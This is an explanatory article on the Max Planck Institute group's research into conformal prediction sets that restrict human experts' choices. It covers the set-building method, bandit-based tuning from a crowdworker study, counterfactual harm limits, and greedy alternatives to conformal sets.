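# Conformal prediction sets for expert decision support: the research at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems

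## The first proposal, 2022–2023: make the expert choose from a short list

A prediction set is a short list of possible answers that a computer system gives to a person who has to classify something, such as a doctor identifying a disease from an X-ray. The system builds the list from the scores of a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to rate every possible label for a new case. A statistical method called conformal prediction determines how long the list must be to include the right answer in at least a chosen share of cases.

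Manuel Gomez Rodriguez's group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany has studied decision making with such lists since January 2022. The group works on "human-centric" machine learning. *AI just needs a little of that human touch*, a European Commission article on CORDIS about the group's HumanML project, describes the aim as supporting human decisions instead of replacing the people who make them. Unusually, the group's first design requires the person to choose an answer from the list. The group calls this person the expert in its papers, although the human data it uses come from online workers, not specialists.

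### The problem of knowing when to trust a prediction

Most decision support systems for classification show one predicted label, and the expert decides whether to accept it. If the expert always accepts or never accepts the label, the expert and classifier together do no better than one of them alone. They can do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity, only if most of the predictions the expert accepts are correct and most of those the expert overrules are wrong.

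Experiments from before 2022 suggest that people are poor at judging which recommendations to follow. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar-looking animals apart and to say which of two photographs showed more people. Without help, participants answered 58.7% of the animal questions and 71.9% of the crowd questions correctly. A correct recommendation raised accuracy to about 90% on both tasks. A wrong one lowered it by 36 percentage points, to roughly 22% for animals and 35% for crowds, and participants rejected wrong recommendations only 28.7% of the time. Half of the study's recommendations were wrong, far more than the underlying models would normally produce, so the overall harm in practice would be smaller. Participants' readiness to follow wrong recommendations is still striking, because most of them could answer the crowd questions unaided.

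Telling people more about a prediction can change how much they rely on it without making them more accurate. Suresh and colleagues showed participants videos about the model's design, training data, past performance and output for the case at hand. Those who watched them followed the recommendations more often, including the wrong ones. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to judge, with a model's help, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and showed half of them the model's confidence in each case. These workers relied on the model more when its confidence was high, but they were no more accurate than the others, probably because the cases that were difficult for the model were also difficult for people, who could do no better when its confidence was low.

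Explanations of individual predictions have a similar record. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a study with 1,626 participants, found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Accuracy rose when the AI was correct and fell when it was wrong, with almost no net change. Still, the human-AI team beat both the people alone and the AI alone in every condition. The researchers had picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, whereas in the earlier experiments they reviewed, the AI was usually much more accurate. In one of these, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0% and the team 74.6%.

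Later reviews have found the same difficulty across many more studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the human and the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. An update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), puts the shortfall at 0.35, although combinations beat people working alone by 0.53. Results vary widely between experiments. Part of the shortfall may also come from how researchers run the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. It also found tentative evidence that studies with feedback on outcomes had better results. But feedback does not always solve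 the problem, since Zhang and colleagues gave it after every trial and still saw the difficulty.

### A list in place of a recommendation

The Max Planck group proposed to avoid the problem instead of training people out of it. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described a system that shows the expert a prediction set and "forcefully asks" them to pick a label from it. The final version was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. A system that does not accept answers from outside the set is called strict.

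In the slides *Improving Decision Making with Machine Learning, Provably*, Gomez Rodriguez presents the idea as simplifying the expert's task instead of solving it. The set may hold a single label for an easy image, but it holds several for a hard one, and the expert uses their own knowledge to choose among them. The expert doesn't have to judge whether to trust the classifier on a particular image, because the rules require a choice from the set either way.

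Whoever sets up the system still has to answer that question by deciding how often the set may leave out the right label. When it does, even an expert who recognises the object at once will give the wrong answer.

### How conformal prediction builds the set

An invented example with four labels (dog, cat, bear and bird) shows the procedure. The designer starts with a calibration set, a collection of images with known labels that played no part in training the classifier. For each image the designer takes the classifier's score for the true label and subtracts it from 1. A low result means that the classifier rated the truth highly, and a high result means that it did not. Suppose that nine calibration images give these results, in order of size:

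0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.70, 0.93

Next the designer chooses α, the acceptable share of misses. Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the true label, so the target coverage is 1 − α. With m calibration images, the cut-off is the calibration result in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. Here m is 9, so for α = 0.2 the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the cut-off is the eighth result, 0.70.

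Suppose the classifier scores a new image dog 0.48, cat 0.35, bear 0.12 and bird 0.05. Subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.52, 0.65, 0.88 and 0.95. The prediction set contains every label whose result is at most the cut-off, so with a cut-off of 0.70 it is {dog, cat}. If the designer tolerates more misses and sets α = 0.3, the cut-off falls to the seventh result, 0.55, and only {dog} remains. With α = 0.1, the cut-off rises to 0.93 and the set grows to {dog, cat, bear}.

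The coverage follows from an argument about ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the nine calibration images, the result for its true label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten results. It ranks in the first eight with probability 8/10, and the true label meets the cut-off of 0.70 in exactly those cases. For any m, if there are no ties, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(m + 1).

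This argument holds even if the classifier is bad. A bad classifier gives high and scattered calibration results, which raises the cut-off and makes the sets longer until they reach the target. The argument does require new cases to resemble the calibration cases. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the old cut-off may no longer give the promised coverage. That coverage is also an average over all cases, so a system with 90% coverage could include the right label for nearly every dog but miss it for many cats.

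### Why a shorter set can help or hurt

To choose α, the designer needs to know how well experts would do with sets of different sizes. Straitouri and colleagues estimated this with a multinomial logit model, a standard model of how people choose among options. The model starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often experts working without the system choose each answer for images of each true label. When the system removes some labels, the model divides the frequencies of the remaining labels by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.

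Suppose the new image is a cat, and that experts working alone answer cat for 60% of cat images, dog for 20%, bear for 15% and bird for 5%. The model predicts that an expert given the set {dog, cat} answers cat with probability 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Adding bear to the set lowers the probability to 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63.

| α | Cut-off | Prediction set | Expert's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
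| 0.3 | 0.55 | {dog} | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | {dog, cat} | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | {dog, cat, bear} | 0.63 |
| No system | – | all four labels | 0.60 |

A shorter set removes wrong answers that the expert might have chosen, but if it also removes the right answer, the expert cannot succeed. The designer has to fix one α for all images before seeing them. The best choice depends on how often the classifier's highest-ranked labels include the correct one and on which labels experts tend to confuse.

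In a strict system, the expert is always wrong when the set omits the true label, so accuracy can never exceed coverage. An expert who is right 95% of the time without the system can therefore improve only if the sets contain the true label more than 95% of the time.

### The search for the best cut-off and its guarantee

Although α can take any value between 0 and 1, the cut-off is always one of the m calibration results, so the designer has at most m different systems to compare. For each one, the method of Straitouri and colleagues builds the prediction sets for a sample of labelled cases, uses the logit model to calculate the expert's chance of success on each case, and averages these chances. It then picks the cut-off with the highest average. No expert has to try the system at this stage, because the designer needs only a record of unaided expert answers to fill in the confusion matrix.

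The researchers proved that, with a probability the designer sets (such as 95%), the expert's accuracy under the chosen cut-off is at most 2ε below their accuracy under the best candidate. The margin is 2ε because chance variation in the sample can make one candidate look up to ε better than it is and the best candidate look up to ε worse, so the search may choose the wrong one. If δ is the accepted probability of failure (0.05 for 95% confidence), ε is about √(ln(m/δ) / 2m).

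For m = 1,200 and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.065, so the guarantee allows accuracy up to 2ε = 0.13 below that of the best cut-off. If the best cut-off would raise an expert's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99, the guarantee would still hold for a system that lowered it to 0.86. The margin shrinks slowly with more data, and reducing 2ε to 0.01 would take roughly 300,000 labelled cases.

The actual loss is likely to be much smaller, because a bound of this type has to hold in the worst case. When accuracy is near 0.95, the standard error of an average over 1,200 cases is at most about 0.006. A designer may reasonably expect the search to work well, but more because of typical behaviour and experiments than because of the theorem.

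The guarantee also requires the logit model to correctly describe how experts choose, which a larger sample cannot ensure. If real experts respond differently to a shortened list, the cut-off that the search finds may not be the best one for them.

### What the simulations found

Straitouri and colleagues first created artificial classification tasks in which they could set the accuracy of both the expert and the classifier. When each alone was right 50% of the time, the expert using the system was right 68% of the time. This improvement over either alone is called complementarity, and it arises because the two make different mistakes. The classifier's scores rule out some labels that the expert would have wrongly chosen, and the expert picks the correct label from those the classifier cannot tell apart.

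An expert with an accuracy of 0.9 gained nothing from a classifier with an accuracy of 0.3. To help such an expert, the sets must contain the correct label more than 90% of the time. A classifier that weak can reach this coverage only with long lists, which exclude few of the wrong labels the expert might choose.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used CIFAR-10H, a public dataset in which online workers sorted small photographs into ten categories such as cat, truck and ship. The workers were right 94.7% of the time. With prediction sets, the simulated expert was right 98.7% to 99.0% of the time, depending on the classifier, which reduced errors from about 5 in 100 images to about 1.

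The researchers also compared conformal sets with lists of a fixed number of top-scoring labels. The fixed lists gave accuracies of 0.967 to 0.980, so a good part of the benefit of conformal sets came from letting the length of the list vary. A list of two labels is needlessly long for a clear photograph of a ship and may be too short for a blurred photograph of an animal.

These results are weaker evidence of how people use prediction sets than the phrase "real expert predictions" in the paper's abstract might suggest. The online workers had labelled the photographs for another purpose, with all ten categories available, and never saw a prediction set. Straitouri and colleagues used the logit model to calculate what the workers would have chosen from one, and they acknowledged that "no real experts actually used our decision support system".

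The calculation also assumes the same pattern of human answers for every image with the same true label, so a sharp photograph of a cat and a barely recognisable one both get the average for cats. This could overstate the system's benefit, because the classifier tends to give long lists for difficult images, and those may be the images on which people need the most help. Zhang and colleagues had found that people and the machine had difficulty with some of the same cases in their income task. In an appendix, Straitouri and colleagues included image difficulty in the simulation and obtained accuracies of 0.981 to 0.987. The improvement over 0.947 therefore does not depend on the assumption, though it is slightly smaller without it.

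### The assumption about irrelevant alternatives

The logit model assumes that the relative popularity of two options does not depend on which other options are available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example, experts looking at cats choose cat three times as often as dog (0.60 against 0.20). The model keeps this ratio at three to one after the system removes bear and bird from the list, so the probabilities become 0.75 for cat and 0.25 for dog.

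People may well behave differently. Someone who answers bear may have noticed a heavy body and a long snout, and without that option would be much more likely to choose dog than cat. If everyone who would have said bear or bird switched to dog, the chance of a correct answer from {dog, cat} would stay at 0.60, and the shorter list would not help on this image. The list could also help more than the model predicts, because an expert who sees that the system has excluded bear might take a second look and recognise the cat. The logit model allows for neither reaction, because in it the list only removes options and tells the expert nothing about the image.

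Straitouri and colleagues ran further simulations in which the expert's choices violated the assumption. They used a parameter, p, to control the severity of the violation and measured how the expert's accuracy changed as the severity changed. Because the researchers had invented the violation, the simulations could show how much error of one particular form the system tolerates, but not how people's choices actually depart from the model or by how much. Measuring that required people's actual choices from prediction sets, which Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) later collected for *Designing Decision Support Systems using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*.

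## The human study, 2023–2024: set size learned from people's choices

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez released the study that collected these choices as a preprint in June 2023 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Their method finds the best α by giving people prediction sets of different sizes and recording which of their answers are right. It replaces the logit model with the assumption that people never do worse when the system shrinks a set that still contains the right answer.

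### Each α as an option to try

With 120 calibration images, the designer has up to 120 systems to compare. Testing each one on many people is slow, and people make avoidable mistakes while using the worse systems. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Here each value of α is a machine, each image shown to a person is a play, and a correct answer is a win.

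Regret measures what the learning costs. If the best α gives 90% accuracy and the designer spends 50 images on a value that gives 80%, the regret grows by 50 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 5 correct answers. In general, write A(α) for people's accuracy with a given α, α* for the best value and α₁, α₂, … for the values tried. The regret after T images is

R(T) = T · A(α*) − [A(α₁) + A(α₂) + … + A(α_T)].

### Two assumptions about shorter sets

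Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez speed up the search by assuming that longer lists are harder to choose from, an idea from research on choice in psychology and marketing. They state a stronger and a weaker version of this assumption.

Interventional monotonicity is the assumption that, for any image, people are on average at least as likely to be right with a smaller prediction set as with a larger one. It applies when the larger set includes every label in the smaller one and the smaller one contains the true label.

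Counterfactual monotonicity is the same claim about each person on each image. Anyone who is right with the larger set would also have been right with the smaller one.

The difference matters because average accuracy can rise with a shorter list even if some people would do worse. Suppose seven out of ten people recognise a cat from a list of three labels and eight out of ten from a list of two. Interventional monotonicity holds, but counterfactual monotonicity fails if one of the seven would have picked dog from the shorter list. This could easily happen with someone who is guessing.

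Researchers can test the claim about averages by giving different people different sets. The search method relies on the claim about individuals, which researchers cannot test directly because each person can see an image for the first time with only one set.

### What one answer reveals

Conformal prediction sets are nested, meaning raising α can only remove labels. For the cat image in the earlier example, the possible sets are {dog}, {dog, cat}, {dog, cat, bear} and all four labels. A person's answer when shown one of these sets is often enough to determine what would have happened with other sets.

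If someone offered {dog, cat} correctly picks cat, they would have failed with {dog}, because a strict system would not have let them answer cat. They might or might not have succeeded with a larger set, where bear or bird could have misled them. If they wrongly pick dog instead, they would also have failed with every larger set, by counterfactual monotonicity. The table covers other sets and answers.

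| Set offered | Answer | With {dog} | With {dog, cat} | With {dog, cat, bear} | With all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {dog, cat} | cat | wrong | right (observed) | unknown | unknown |
| {dog, cat} | dog | wrong | wrong (observed) | wrong | wrong |
| {dog, cat, bear} | cat | wrong | right | right (observed) | unknown |
| {dog, cat, bear} | bear | wrong | unknown | wrong (observed) | wrong |
| {dog} | dog | wrong (observed) | unknown | unknown | unknown |

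The entries for {dog} need no assumption about people, since that set leaves out the right answer. All the other inferences depend on counterfactual monotonicity.

### Searching from the middle

The search method is a version of successive elimination, a standard bandit algorithm that tries every remaining option in turn and then discards those that are clearly worse than another. The new version, counterfactual successive elimination, starts each round at the median of the remaining α values:

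1. The system shows a person an image with the prediction set for the median α.
2. If the answer is right, the outcome for every larger α follows. Those sets are smaller, so the person would have been right wherever the set still contains the true label and wrong elsewhere.
3. If the answer is wrong although the set contained the true label, the person would also have been wrong for every smaller α, because those sets are larger.
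4. If the set left out the true label, so does every smaller set, and the person would have been wrong with all of them.
5. The system moves to the median of the α values that still have no outcome and repeats the process with a new image.

Each trial settles the outcome for about half of the remaining α values, so about seven trials can replace 120. The method then calculates the average accuracy for each α, with a margin of error of √(2 ln T / n), where T is the planned number of trials and n is the number of outcomes for that α. It discards an α if its average plus its margin is below another α's average minus that α's margin, then starts a new round with those that remain.

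For ordinary successive elimination, expected regret after t trials grows at most in proportion to √(m · t · log T), where m is the number of options. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez give a bound of √(t · log m · log T) for their version. They call this an exponential improvement because log m replaces m. With 120 options, the bound is about four times smaller, ignoring constants.

The proof of this bound may have a gap, because the inferred outcomes are not a random sample. Suppose two options remain, both always include the true label, and people are right 80% of the time with the shorter sets and 70% with the longer ones. The method tries the shorter sets first. A wrong answer also counts as a failure for the longer sets. After a right answer, the method tries the longer sets on a new image, where people succeed 70% of the time. The recorded success rate for the longer sets is therefore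 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% instead of 70%. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its true value, without accounting for this selection.

The margins are also wide for a study of realistic size. If every round takes seven trials, each α gets about 154 outcomes from 1,080 trials, and its margin is about 0.30. The method could then discard an α only if its estimated accuracy was 60 percentage points below another's.

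Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also added the inferred outcomes to UCB1, a bandit algorithm that always picks the option with the highest average plus margin. This version had lower regret in their experiments, but they have no proof for it, because the number of outcomes it can infer varies unpredictably from trial to trial. Both versions require the correct label after each answer, so a designer has to run them on labelled cases or in a setting where the correct label becomes known later.

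### The study with 2,751 participants

To test the method, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs, each showing an object from one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle, oven or truck. The photographs came from ImageNet16H, a public collection in which visual noise makes the objects hard to recognise. The researchers chose a noise level at which people often, but not always, identify the object correctly.

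The classifier was VGG-19, an image-recognition network from 2015. The researchers used 120 of the photographs for calibration, and the classifier was right on 84.8% of the other 1,080. People choosing from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time. To achieve complementarity, people using the system therefore had to be right more than 84.8% of the time.

The researchers worked out every prediction set that the calibration images could produce for each photograph, which gave 19,200 pairs of a photograph and a set. They collected about ten answers per pair. From these answers, they could calculate people's accuracy for each α and identify the best α. They could also replay any search method on the stored answers, as if it were choosing the sets live.

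The researchers replayed six methods 30 times each, over 1,080 trials. The methods were successive elimination and UCB1, each run with no inferred outcomes, with only the inferences that need no assumption about people, and with the assumption of counterfactual monotonicity. The two versions that assumed monotonicity clearly had the lowest regret. This suggests that the assumption is at least a useful approximation for these photographs, although a method can find a good α even if some of its inferences about individuals are wrong.

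The replay also showed that the 2022 method lost accuracy by relying on the logit model to choose α. The values found by the new methods gave higher accuracy. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, later compared the logit model's predictions with people's real accuracy on the same data. The two differed, but they rose and fell together as the sets changed. The model was therefore a reasonable guide to the general effect of set size but less reliable for choosing the exact value of α.

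### Why the strict system won

The study also compared the strict system with a lenient one, in which participants saw the prediction set but could select "Other" to choose a label outside it. If the set was empty, which can happen when α is large, participants in both versions could choose from all 16 labels.

The strict system was more accurate than the lenient one across the whole range of competitive α values, even though the lenient system never forces a person into a mistake.

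Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot this comparison as two curves and do not state the highest accuracy on either. The best strict accuracy should lie between 0.848 and 0.90, because the plot's scale ends below 0.90 and the 2024 paper on harm cites the study as empirical support for complementarity.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough accuracy figure for what appears to be the lenient system. It reuses the study's answers from people who saw sets with α = 0.05. On a test sample of about 240 photographs, these people were right about 85% of the time, compared with about 77% for unaided people in an earlier experiment. If the answers do come from the lenient system, people who were free to ignore the sets did about as well as the classifier alone.

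The lenient system gains when the set omits the true label and the person chooses it anyway, and loses when the set contains the true label and the person chooses a label outside the set. At every α, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted fewer instances of the first case than of the second. Their figure caption describes the second case as all wrong answers given when the set contained the true label, which would include mistakes that people also make in a strict system. The description they released with their code gives the more relevant definition, which counts only answers from outside the set.

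This result is less surprising given how often each kind of case can arise. With α = 0.05, the set leaves out the true label for about 5% of images. If people chose the true label from outside the set for half of these, they would gain 2.5 percentage points. They would lose more than that if they wrongly chose a label outside the set for just 3% of the other images. The strict system would not necessarily prevent all of these errors, because a person confined to the set might still pick a wrong label from it. The direct comparison of accuracy is therefore better evidence than the counts, which mainly help to explain it.

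### How well the assumptions held

To test interventional monotonicity, the researchers sorted the photographs into five groups by how often people identified them correctly. Within each group, they compared people's accuracy across set sizes, using only sets that contained the true label. People were more accurate with smaller sets, except on easy photographs, where they were almost always right. This pattern held for both the more accurate and the less accurate half of the participants. In the 2024 paper on harm, Straitouri and colleagues repeated the test separately for each true label and found similar results.

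The assumption concerns individual photographs, but there were too few answers per photograph to test it at that level. The tests used group averages instead, which could hide reversals on some photographs. The mix of photographs also changes with set size. A two-label set contains the right label only if the classifier ranks it first or second, while a ten-label set also contains it for photographs where the classifier ranks it as low as tenth. If those photographs are also harder for people, accuracy will fall as sets grow even if the length of the list has no effect. Grouping photographs by difficulty reduces this problem but may not remove it.

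The researchers also tested what happens when the assumption fails. For 30%, 60% or all of the photographs, they shuffled the "right" and "wrong" marks among each photograph's answers to sets that contained the true label. This broke the link between set size and success on that photograph. When they did this for all the photographs, the α chosen by the UCB1 version gave accuracy only 3.8% below that of the best α.

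That is reassuring for tasks in which list length makes little difference. It is weaker evidence about tasks in which longer lists help, for example because an extra option prompts a person to look again. Shuffling removes the advantage of short lists but does not give long lists an advantage.

### How much of the gain is automation

When a strict system shows a single label, the person has to choose it, so the answer is always the classifier's top choice. Part of the improvement over unaided people therefore comes from replacing their judgement with the classifier's. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez do not report how often this happened at the best α, but readers could count it using the study's public data and code.

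Letting the classifier answer every question would have raised accuracy from 76.0%, the level people reached unaided, to 84.8%, a gain of 8.8 percentage points. If the best strict system stayed below 90%, it gained less than 14 points over unaided people, and full automation would have achieved more than three fifths of that gain.

The rest of the gain must come from photographs on which people had a choice, because the person and the classifier always give the same answer on a one-label set. This part, at most about five points, is the evidence that people added something. One-label sets don't affect the comparison of set sizes, because the researchers excluded them from it.

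The balance could be different with specialists. The study covered one kind of image task, and its participants were less accurate than the classifier, so a person who rejected the classifier's prediction set was often wrong. A radiologist who is more accurate than the classifier would have better reasons to choose a label outside the set, and a strict system would block more good decisions. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with experts such as doctors but note that these are expensive. Their own study cost £7,150 and included no such experts.

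## Harm, better sets and sequences of actions, 2024–2025

A strict system can raise average accuracy and still force some people into mistakes they would have avoided alone. Straitouri and colleagues worked out how to measure and limit these mistakes in their 2024 paper on harm. That year the group also looked for sets more helpful than those conformal prediction can build, and in 2025 it moved from single answers to sequences of actions.

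### What counts as harm

Straitouri and colleagues say a system causes counterfactual harm when a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the system. For example, a doctor might be able to recognise a disease on an X-ray, but if the system leaves it off the list of diseases the doctor may choose from, the doctor has to name another one. Average harm is the share of all cases in which counterfactual harm occurs.

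Improvements on other cases do not cancel harm. If a system corrects 13 answers out of 100 and makes 4 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by 9 percentage points, but the average harm is still 0.04.

Jonathan Richens and colleagues had proposed a similar definition in 2022. They start from the answer a person gave with the system and consider what that person would have answered alone. Straitouri and colleagues start from the unaided answer and consider what the person would have answered with the system. Averaged over the same people and cases, the two definitions give the same number, because both count people who are right alone and wrong with the system. However, a designer using Richens's definition has to put the system into use, and perhaps harm people, to find out how harmful it is, while a record of unaided answers can be enough for the newer definition.

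### Measuring harm from unaided answers

Unaided answers do not show what the same people would have done with the system, but the two monotonicity assumptions from the human study help to fill this gap. In an invented example, 100 people answer alone, and the designer then checks which of the system's sets would have contained the true label:

| Unaided answer | Set contains the truth | Set misses the truth | Total |
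|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 | 24 |

The system would certainly have harmed the 4 people who were right on their own but whose sets don't contain the correct answer. It could not have harmed the 24 who were wrong on their own. That leaves the 72 who were right on their own and whose sets contain the correct answer.

Under counterfactual monotonicity, all 72 would have been right again, because removing wrong options never leads anyone to a wrong answer. So the average harm is exactly 4 in 100, or 0.04.

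Interventional monotonicity concerns only averages, so it allows some of the 72 to go wrong if enough others improve. Of the 87 people whose set contains the truth, 15 were wrong alone, so at most 15 would be wrong with the shorter list. In the worst case, all 15 would be people who had been right alone. The average harm therefore lies between 0.04 and 0.19.

The stronger assumption could easily fail where people partly guess. If people whose set contains the correct answer chose it 90% of the time, whether or not they were right without the set, about 7 of the 72 would choose wrongly. The average harm would then be 0.11, nearly three times the figure under counterfactual monotonicity.

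The weaker, testable assumption often gives a range too wide to be useful. For the VGG-19 classifier on the photographs used in the human study, Straitouri and colleagues found an upper bound of about 0.23 at every cut-off. This is roughly the error rate of unaided people, who were right 77.1% of the time. Even a system that shows all 16 labels, which changes nothing and so cannot cause harm, gets this upper bound. A designer who relied only on this assumption could not show that any of these systems keeps harm below 0.05. The useful guarantees all need counterfactual monotonicity, and Straitouri and colleagues advise caution about using it where the stakes are high.

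### Keeping harm below a limit

To keep average harm below a chosen limit h, the researchers use conformal risk control. This extension of conformal prediction can limit the average of any loss that never rises as the sets grow. Here the loss is 1 if the person was right alone and the set misses the truth, and 0 otherwise. The designer raises the cut-off, which lengthens the sets, until the n calibration cases satisfy

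(number of harmful cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ h.

The extra 1 in the numerator makes the rule cautious, because it counts the next, unseen case as harmful. With 120 calibration cases and h = 0.05, the rule permits five harmful cases, since 6/121 is just below 0.05. With h = 0.01 it permits none, because one harmful case in 120, a rate of about 0.008, becomes 2/121, or about 0.017, under the rule. No cut-off can satisfy h = 0.01 with fewer than 99 cases. With 1,200 cases, the rule permits 11 harmful ones at that level.

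If counterfactual monotonicity holds, the rule keeps expected harm at or below h. This expectation is an average over both the random choice of calibration cases and the new case, so a system built from an unlucky calibration set can still exceed the limit.

A designer could also limit harm without any human data. Under counterfactual monotonicity, harm occurs only when the set omits the correct answer, so a system with 99% coverage cannot have an average harm above 0.01. With data on people's unaided answers, the designer can use smaller sets, because omitting the correct answer does not count as harm when the person would have been wrong anyway. In the example above, the sets omit the correct answer 13 times, but only 4 of these omissions are harmful.

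### The price of less harm

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method with five classifiers on ImageNet16H, the collection of noisy photographs behind the human study. They had unaided answers from 145 people. They used images at noise levels 80, 95 and 110, where a higher number means the image is harder to classify. For each of 50 random splits, they calibrated on a tenth of the images and measured harm on the rest. They estimated people's accuracy with the logit model and, for VGG-19 at noise level 110, also from the choices people made in the human study.

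Every system that removed any labels caused some harm, as expected, since a system can avoid harm only if it never removes a label that someone would have correctly chosen. At noise level 110, the most accurate systems all exceeded the harm limit of h = 0.01. The real choices showed the same conflict between accuracy and avoiding harm as the simulated ones. There was almost no conflict at the two easier noise levels.

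The method usually kept harm below the limit but also rejected many acceptable cut-offs. It rejected fewer when the calibration set was larger.

A hospital that insisted on h = 0.01 might therefore have to reject the most accurate system and accept more wrong diagnoses overall. Straitouri and colleagues appeal to the medical principle "first, do no harm", which treats causing an injury as worse than failing to prevent one. That is a reasonable position for a system that overrules doctors, but the interests of patients who would have received a correct diagnosis with the rejected system also matter. The designer has to choose h, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. The researchers acknowledge that their method treats all mistakes as equally serious and that average harm can be low even when one group of patients suffers much more.

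A later proposal from the University of Pennsylvania avoids assumptions about human choices by changing the task. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) have the person propose a set of plausible labels, after which the AI removes some and adds others. They define harm as the removal of a true label that the person had included. The designer limits how often this happens and sets how often the AI must add a true label that the person missed. The method uses one cut-off for labels the person proposed and another for the rest, and calibration data are enough to set both. Its guarantee covers only what the final set contains, so a person might still choose the wrong label from it. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the approach to repeated exchanges. A designer cannot calibrate the cut-offs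 for these in advance, because the AI's earlier sets affect the person's later proposals.

### Sets that conformal prediction cannot build

Conformal prediction adds labels in the order of the classifier's scores, so it can't include a label while leaving out one with a higher score. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), De Toni, Okati and colleagues showed that this restriction can reduce accuracy.

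In their example, an image has label 1 with probability 0.40, label 2 with probability 0.35 and label 3 with probability 0.25, and the classifier's scores match these probabilities exactly. When the true label is 1, the expert working alone picks each of the three labels equally often. When the true label is 2 or 3, the expert picks it with probability 0.6 and picks label 1 with probability 0.4.

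With the logit model, which rescales these frequencies to fit a shorter list, the chance of a correct answer is as follows:

| Set | Truth is 1 | Truth is 2 | Truth is 3 | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| {1, 2} | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.41 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Conformal prediction can produce only the sets in the top three rows or an empty set, so its best accuracy is 0.49. The set {2, 3} does better because it removes the label that confuses the expert. The expert can no longer be right when the true label is 1, but was right in only a third of those cases before.

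The set {2, 3} also causes considerable harm. Without a prediction set, the expert correctly chooses label 1 in 13% of all cases. Because {2, 3} excludes label 1, the expert gets all of these cases wrong when choosing from it. The average harm is therefore at least 0.13, compared with zero for the full list. A designer with a harm limit of 0.05 would have to reject {2, 3} despite its higher accuracy.

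Finding the best set is simple with three labels but can be very hard with many. De Toni and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in a reasonable time as the number of labels grows unless P = NP, which is widely doubted. Their proof uses a problem known to be hard, finding a large group of people in a network who all know each other. It turns each person into a label and assumes that the expert never confuses the labels of two people who know each other. If a set contains only the labels of people who all know each other, the expert always picks the true label when it is in the set. A method that found the best set would therefore also solve the network problem.

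With L labels, showing only the most probable one always gives at least 1/L of the best possible accuracy. De Toni and colleagues showed that no fast method can guarantee a substantially better approximation in every case, again unless P = NP.

### A greedy search for better sets

These results concern the worst case, and a simple method may still work well on ordinary tasks. De Toni and colleagues proposed a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead:

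1. Rank the labels by the classifier's scores.
2. Take the top k labels, starting with k = 1, and begin with an empty set.
3. Add whichever of these labels gives the highest estimated accuracy, and repeat until the set contains all k.
4. Do the same for every k up to the full number of labels, and keep the best set found at any step.

For 16 labels, the search evaluates 816 candidate sets instead of all 65,535 non-empty sets. Each round ends with the full set of top k labels, so the search also covers every non-empty set that conformal prediction could produce. The set it chooses therefore has an estimated accuracy at least as high as any of those sets. This estimate relies on the classifier's scores and the logit model.

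The greedy search does not always find the best set. In the three-label example, it starts with label 1, the best single choice, then adds 2 and then 3. It never evaluates {2, 3} and ends with {1, 2, 3}, the same set that conformal prediction produces.

In the researchers' simulations, the method matched an exhaustive search. On ImageNet16H they simulated an expert from real people's unaided answers and obtained these accuracies with VGG-19:

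| Noise level | Expert alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| 95 | 0.859 | 0.895 | 0.946 | 0.951 |
| 110 | 0.771 | 0.857 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| 125 | 0.603 | 0.792 | 0.860 | 0.874 |

The gain at noise level 110 was 0.6 percentage points, about as large as the standard deviation across the ten random splits. At level 125 it was 1.4 points. Gains were larger in artificial tasks with less accurate experts. In one of these tasks, the expert was right 38% of the time working alone, 73% with the best conformal sets and 78% with greedy sets. The greedy sets were larger on average, but they less often contained both the true label and the label the expert most often confused with it.

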